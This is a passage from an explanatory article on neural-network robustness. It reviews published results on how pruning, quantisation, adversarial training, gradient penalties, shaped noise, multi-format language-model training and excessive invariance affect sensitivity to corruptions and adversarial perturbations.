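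Most of these comparisons involve networks that would be easy to prune but have not been pruned. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, no pruned version matched the accuracy or robustness of the ordinary unpruned network. But at high pruning levels, networks prepared for pruning kept much more of both than the ordinary network did. Setting the pruning level separately for each layer and keeping the dominant neurons similar in strength reduced the losses.

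### When pruning could help

Barsbey and colleagues acknowledge that compression can also help. It can reduce the overall size of the weights and remove the network's sensitivity to off-data directions. In the mug classifier with 1,000 leftover weights of size 0.1, the one useful weight is 2, so deleting every weight smaller than 0.5 would lower the input gradient from 3.74 to 2 without changing any output on the training data. Attacks through the unused inputs would stop working. In a real network, some small weights are useful, and pruning by size alone would delete them along with the leftovers.

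These opposing effects may explain why published results conflict. Barsbey and colleagues cite work by Yangqi Feng and colleagues in which moderate sparsity made networks more robust but extreme sparsity made them fragile. For corrupted images, James Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in 2021 that pruning can preserve or improve robustness. Their best results came from methods that search for a small trainable network within a large one, rather than from more traditional pruning. The fraction of weights removed therefore doesn't predict robustness well unless one also knows which weights were removed and how the remaining ones are distributed.

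### Coarser weights

Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) tested quantisation in *Recti-Q* by rounding the weights of pretrained image classifiers to 4 bits and evaluating the classifiers without retraining. The table gives results for DeiT-small, a vision transformer with about 22 million weights, at the highest corruption level in ImageNet-C.

| Images | Original weights | 4-bit weights | Change in points |
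|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 79.85% | 78.94% | −0.91 |
| Low contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | −5.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | −4.30 |
| Shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | −4.06 |
| Impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | −3.90 |

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues chose some of the hardest corruptions for this comparison, so the average loss over all corruptions may be smaller. Rounding also reduced accuracy on an unfamiliar style of image. When the same model was trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, rounding left its accuracy on those styles at 96.38% but lowered accuracy on sketches from 68.59% to 64.57%.

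These results show that measuring information by the training loss can miss information that matters on other kinds of data. Rounding the weights had little effect on accuracy for familiar images, so by that measure the lost digits held little information. But losing them made the network less robust to corrupted images and sketches.

Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues partly reversed the accuracy loss from quantisation with a small correction to the output layer, trained on 5% of ImageNet's ordinary training images. The correction recovered 2.68 of the 5.62 points lost on low-contrast images but less than half a point on each kind of noise. In a ResNet-50, it raised accuracy under impulse noise from 19.68% to 27.04%, well above the original network's 19.83%, so the correction can do more than repair rounding errors. That ResNet-50 is a poor test of quantisation itself, because the procedure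 reduced its file size by only about 7%.

### Results by type of compression

The networks in these comparisons have at most a few hundred million weights, far fewer than current language models have. In the table, "better" and "worse" refer to the more compressed network.

| Sense of compression | Test | Effect on robustness | Network size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted activations | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A | Better | ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, about 25 million weights and up |
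| Restricted activations | Strong attacks on CIFAR-10 | Unclear: at most 15.8% accuracy, against 0% | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights |
| Flat minimum | Fine-tuned CLIP on renditions, sketches and ImageNet-A | Worse, probably because of the learning rate | About 90 million weights in the image encoder |
| Flat minimum | BERT on sentences with misleading shortcuts | No clear relationship | Over 100 million weights |
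| Flat minimum, by rescaling the last layer | Weak attacks on CIFAR-10 | Smaller rise in loss, same predictions | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights |
| Weights concentrated in few neurons or directions | Attacks on several image datasets | Worse | From one hidden layer to vision transformers and CLIP |
| Half the weights removed from one flat layer | Averaged CLIP networks on ImageNet-A | Better in two failed cases | CLIP |
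| 4-bit weights | Severe corruption and unfamiliar styles | Worse | DeiT-small, about 22 million weights |

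## What changes when training penalises sensitivity

Penalising sensitivity during training targets it more directly than compressing the network does. It also tests the explanation that networks stay sensitive to irrelevant changes because the usual training loss doesn't penalise that sensitivity. If the explanation is right, penalising sensitivity to one kind of variation should remove it, but reduce sensitivity to other kinds less.

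### Augmentation, consistency losses and noise

Data augmentation replaces each training input x with a randomly altered copy t(x), such as a darker version of a photograph, and keeps the label y. Training then minimises

the average over x and t of L(f(t(x)), y),

where f is the network and L is the loss. This average covers only the alterations that the designer chose.

A consistency loss also compares the outputs for two versions of the same input:

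L(f(x), y) + λ · KL(f(x) ‖ f(t(x))).

Suppose a network gives "mug" a probability of 95% in daylight and 70% in lamplight. The KL term is then 0.20 nats, and it falls to zero if the two probabilities become equal. The term doesn't use the label, so it works on unlabelled images. However, it would also be zero for a network that gave every image the same output. Many label-free methods prevent this by pushing apart the representations of different images.

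Noise can serve as a penalty too. If training adds small random noise with covariance C to the activations, and the loss is half the squared error, the average loss rises by about

½ gᵀCg,

where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activations. If the noise varies in only one direction, training penalises sensitivity in that direction alone, so choosing C amounts to choosing a nuisance. Noise on the weights gives less control, since Braun and colleagues showed that in linear networks it doesn't restrict the response to inputs that never vary in training.

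### Adversarial training

Augmentation and noise penalise average sensitivity. Adversarial training penalises the worst case, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the weights and S is the set of permitted changes, for example all changes of at most 8 brightness levels (out of 255) per colour value.

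The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network. It starts from a random permitted change to the training image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It then moves every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats from the resulting image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, with a step size of 2 brightness levels.

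The outer minimisation is an ordinary training step on the altered images with their original labels. A new attack on the updated network then alters the next batch.

Danskin's theorem implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case change is also the right gradient for lowering the worst-case loss. ReLU networks are not smooth, and the seven-step attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around the same image, they found many different maxima with similar losses. A much worse change could still exist that gradient-based searches rarely find.

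A network trained without adversarial training classified 99.2% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a one-step attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. With adversarial training, accuracy was 98.8% on ordinary digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave 87.3% accuracy on ordinary images and 45.8% under the strongest attack, and later methods have raised accuracy under attack to about 74%.

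Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against a weak attack, which alters each image in a single large step, learned to handle the narrow range of images this produces but were not robust to attacks with many steps. Capacity also mattered, because small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits gave the same answer for every image when trained against the stronger attack.

### Penalising the input gradient

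A cheaper approach replaces the inner search with the first-order estimate of how much the best attack raises the loss, calculated at the original image. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, minimised

0.8 · L + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|,

with ε = 4/255. Dividing by σ = 0.225 converts ε to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. They trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet and tested it with AutoAttack.

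| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Attack limit 1/255 | Attack limit 2/255 | Attack limit 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The network trained with the gradient penalty was trained without any attacked images, yet it reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the compute. This is strong evidence that sensitivity persists under ordinary training because ordinary training doesn't penalise it. Gradient obfuscation is unlikely to explain the result, because AutoAttack includes attacks that don't rely on gradients, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the limit on perturbation size grew.

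Earlier work had found gradient penalties much less effective, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the difference to the activation function. When they replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50 with smooth versions, the network became almost as robust with the gradient penalty as with adversarial training. The ReLU version, trained the same way, lost much of its ordinary accuracy and gained little robustness. A likely reason is that minimising a gradient requires differentiating it again, and a ReLU's slope jumps between 0 and 1 instead of changing gradually.

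Both methods lowered the Swin Transformer's accuracy on ordinary images by about 6 or 7 points. If the sensitivity had come only from leftover weights in off-data directions, removing it should not have reduced accuracy. The drop fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that some fragile patterns help classify ordinary images, although a strong penalty could also make a network less accurate in other ways.

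### Gradients that follow the data

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a network's sensitivity lies along directions in which the data vary. To know those directions exactly, they trained a generator on handwritten digits and used its output as the dataset. The images have 1,024 pixels, but around any one image they vary in only ten independent directions. They projected the input gradient onto these ten directions and divided the projection's length by that of the whole gradient. For a random gradient, this ratio would be about √(10/1024), or 0.1.

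The component of the gradient along the data averaged 0.31 of the gradient's full length after ordinary training and 0.68 after adversarial training, or about 10% and 46% of its squared length. Adversarial training also raised this fraction on the other datasets tested, including CIFAR-10 and medical images.

During ordinary training, the score started at the random level, rose quickly, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the fall. Leftover starting weights can explain the low score at the beginning but not the later fall. The dimpled manifold account, in which training builds up sensitivity, fits the fall better. Melamed and colleagues showed that weight decay or smaller starting weights can be enough to reduce the sensitivity left over from the starting weights.

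Good accuracy doesn't guarantee that a classifier's gradients align with the data. Bordt and colleagues constructed a problem on which a classifier makes no errors, even though its gradient is perpendicular to the data for almost half of the inputs.

### Other sizes and types of change

Robustness to attacks often stops near the limit on pixel changes used in training. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, lost accuracy sharply just beyond it. The ImageNet networks degraded more gradually. The accuracy gap between the gradient penalty and adversarial training stayed below ten points as the limit grew to 32/255, eight times the training value.

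Evidence is mixed on whether robustness to one type of attack transfers to others. The digit classifier kept much of its accuracy when Mądry and colleagues limited the total Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each pixel. But *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which training against one type of small change made networks less robust to others.

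Adding noise to the activations gives a clearer comparison, because researchers can match the noise to a particular change in the images. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, trained a small convolutional network on pictures of clothing and recorded how a change such as motion blur shifted the activations of one layer. They then added random noise with the same covariance as those shifts to that layer, froze the weights up to it, and retrained the later layers on unaltered images.

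On strongly blurred images, accuracy was 30% without noise and 64% with noise shaped by blur. Noise of the same overall strength, spread equally over all directions, gave 29%. The gain therefore came from the direction of the noise, as the formula ½ gᵀCg would suggest.

Noise shaped by one everyday change, such as blur, gave little or no benefit against most other everyday changes. But noise shaped by any of three gradient-based attacks worked about equally well against all the attacks Preble and colleagues tried, and noise shaped by random pixel noise worked nearly as well. Small changes spread across many pixels probably move the activations in similar directions, whereas blurring a picture and covering part of it do not. Part of the robustness to attacks may be misleading, because shaped noise had a much smaller advantage against an attack that doesn't use gradients.

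The results on corruptions agree with the CLIP experiments, in which training on renditions helped with renditions but not with natural photographs.

### Classes with few examples

A nuisance such as rotation affects every class in much the same way, so a network could in principle learn from the common classes to ignore it in the rare ones. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this with 49 classes of handwritten Japanese characters. They made three versions of the dataset, one that randomly varied each image's rotation, one its background brightness and one its stroke thickness. The largest class had 4,828 training images and the smallest had 5. Because some characters might be easier to classify than others, they repeated the experiment with 30 different assignments of sizes to classes.

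Researchers altered new test images from each class further and measured the KL divergence between the network's outputs before and after. For a fully invariant network, the divergence would be zero. For all three nuisances, the outputs changed more in smaller classes. A network could therefore be invariant to rotation for a common character but still sensitive to it for a rare one.

Showing the rare classes more often reduced the problem but didn't solve it, because repeating five images adds no new rotations. In a control experiment, every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more altered versions of them. The same pattern appeared, so the variety of alterations mattered more than the number of characters.

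Zhou and colleagues trained a generator without class labels to imitate the variation in the dataset, and used it to alter images from the small classes. This made classifiers more invariant on those classes and improved their accuracy. The team did not try the method with rotation, which generators of this kind had not been shown to learn.

### Training a language model on several question formats

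*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* applies augmentation to text. The researchers rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings of each format. A model solved a question in a given format if it answered at least two of the three wordings correctly. The table shows the share of questions that GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, solved after different kinds of training.

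| Extra training | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open | All four formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 17.8% |
| Every question in all formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

In the 30% row, the researchers expanded the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between formats. The multiple-choice control used the same number of training examples and improved multiple-choice answers but not consistency, so the gain in consistency came from the variety of formats rather than from extra training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of questions solved in all formats similarly rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with full training, but only to 6.8% with the control.

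Part of this gain comes from the model getting better at the harder formats, but its answers also became more consistent. Among the questions GLM4-9B solved as fill-in-the-blank, the share it also solved in every other format rose from 49% to 60%, compared with 53% for the control.

The study trained and tested on the same four formats, so it doesn't test transfer to a new one. On an outside benchmark of reasoning tasks, full training raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the format. The format also isn't a pure nuisance. Multiple-choice options give information that an open question doesn't, so even an ideal model might solve a problem in one format but not the other.

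### Changing the content without changing the output

A network can also be insensitive to changes that alter the right answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using a version of the reversible classifier in which even the last step can be undone. The network turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers and classifies the image using only 1,000 of them, one score for each ImageNet class. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to that of standard networks such as ResNet-18 (30.4%).

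"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" combined the 1,000 class scores from one photograph with the remaining outputs from another and ran a reversible network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. This worked for almost any pair of images. A gradient search produced similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, so the effect isn't limited to reversible networks.

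Jacobsen and colleagues blame the cross-entropy loss. If z_s is the scores and z_n is the ignored numbers, the information about the label splits into two parts:

I(x;y) = I(z_s;y) + I(z_n;y|z_s).

Suppose shape and background each identify the object in every training photograph of a mug or a bowl. Scores based on the background alone contain the full 1 bit of information about the label, and the second term is zero. The ignored numbers may still describe the shape perfectly, but using the shape would not improve the training objective.

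The theory of minimal representations doesn't rule out a network that records only the background, because that representation is sufficient and minimal here. A penalty on information would even discourage the network from also recording the shape.

As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the label from z_n, and trained the main network to make that classifier fail. This forces evidence about the label into the scores. They tested the method on handwritten digits, adding a cue to the training images that predicted the digit perfectly. The cue was either a single pixel whose position encoded the digit or a background texture. At test time, they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random.

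| Network | Training error, pixel cue | Test error without the pixel | Test error with random textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Reversible network, cross-entropy | 0.00% | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Reversible network, added objective | 0.02% | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The new objective reduced the errors considerably, but removing one pixel still causes the network to misclassify a third of digits, so it relies heavily on that pixel.

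### Training against changes that are too large

Adversarial training can directly cause excessive invariance. For an input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its correct label. If training makes the output constant for all perturbations up to a size larger than ε*(x), the network must misclassify some of the perturbed inputs. If that size is smaller than ε*(x), the network may remain sensitive to larger perturbations that don't affect the correct label.

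The limits used for handwritten digits are large enough to allow changes that alter which digit people see. A limit of 0.4 per pixel lets someone fade a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background. Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a digit, finds the most similar training image of another class after small shifts and rotations, and changes the digit to look more like that image within the limit. They also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

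At a limit of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of 100 digits and the hand edits on 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% accuracy under any change of up to 0.4. The network's labels matched people's on 63% of the program's images (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and 12% of the hand-edited ones, about the same as guessing. The guarantee was correct, but its accuracy was measured against the original labels, even when people saw a different digit.

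Ordinary training did better than adversarial training on this test. When images were altered within a limit of 0.3 and people gave them a new label, an undefended ResNet-18 agreed with that label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained with the same limit never did. These percentages are rough because people saw a new class in only about a fifth of the 100 images. But across a larger set of networks, agreement with people fell as the training limit rose, and even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than undefended ones.

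Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the standard digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, even after changes of 0.4, but it would be a poor guide to handwriting in general. Adding small rotations and shifts during adversarial training made networks agree with people more often, but those trained with large limits still did worse than an undefended network.

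Perturbation limits for photographs are much smaller, so the problem is less acute at 4/255. But the distance between two images is still a poor measure of how much their meaning differs. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by the same Euclidean distance as random noise that people could barely see.

### Inputs that only the network treats as equivalent

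Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for invariances without specifying in advance how the input might change. They recorded a network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. The resulting model metamer differs from the original image but is equivalent to it for the network from that layer onwards. If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object.

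About 20 people in each experiment sorted images into 16 categories. For all ten standard vision networks in the main tests, participants recognised metamers from early layers fairly well. Their recognition fell almost to chance (about 6%) for metamers from the latest layers, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as they did the originals. The pattern was the same for two speech-recognition networks, where the metamers sounded like noise.

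Consistency losses didn't prevent unrecognisable late-layer metamers. These also appeared in four networks trained without labels to give similar representations to altered copies of an image. Training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape, didn't prevent them either.

Adversarial training made metamers significantly more recognisable, but training with random changes of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, late-layer metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images. The improvement was only weakly related to how robust the network became. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31, which could be due to chance. In another comparison, two modified networks were equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers.

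These invariances seem to be largely specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this. The study matched an image to several networks at once and could produce recognisable metamers even for late layers.

However, metamers are far from any natural input, so they don't show that a network makes mistakes on ordinary photographs. The search for them also starts from noise, which makes it more likely to find noise-like images from a set of equivalent images that may be very large.

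Adversarial training made networks' invariances more like people's in Feather and colleagues' study and less like people's in Tramèr and colleagues' study. Feather and colleagues matched activations inside the network and let the image change without limit, while Tramèr and colleagues tested the final label under limited changes. A network can have more human-like activations and still mislabel a digit redrawn within the limit on changes used in training.

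### Specifying what is irrelevant

Each of these penalties depends on specifying which input changes don't matter. Augmentation and consistency losses use a list of alterations, noise uses a covariance, and gradient penalties and adversarial training use a distance measure with a limit.

A perfect description of nuisance variation would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier, and Tramèr and colleagues prove this for descriptions based on distance. Suppose a distance measure always placed a photograph of a mug closer to every other mug than to any bowl. Anyone could then classify a new photograph by checking whether it was closer to a known mug or a known bowl, so finding the measure would already solve the classification task.

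Rough descriptions of harmless changes are still useful, since changing each pixel by 4/255 rarely turns one object into another. They fail when a change is harmless for most inputs but not all. Rotating a photograph of a mug leaves it a mug, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. Zhou and colleagues' generator learns the alterations from data instead of using a list, but it relies on them being harmless in every class. In text, a small change of wording can reverse an instruction, as happened in an early version of Bellibatlu and colleagues' benchmark.

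Labels alone can't always show which input variation a network should ignore. In the digits with a planted pixel, the pixel and the shape predict the label equally well. Choosing between them requires either examples in which they predict different labels or a person who knows that the task is to read handwriting.
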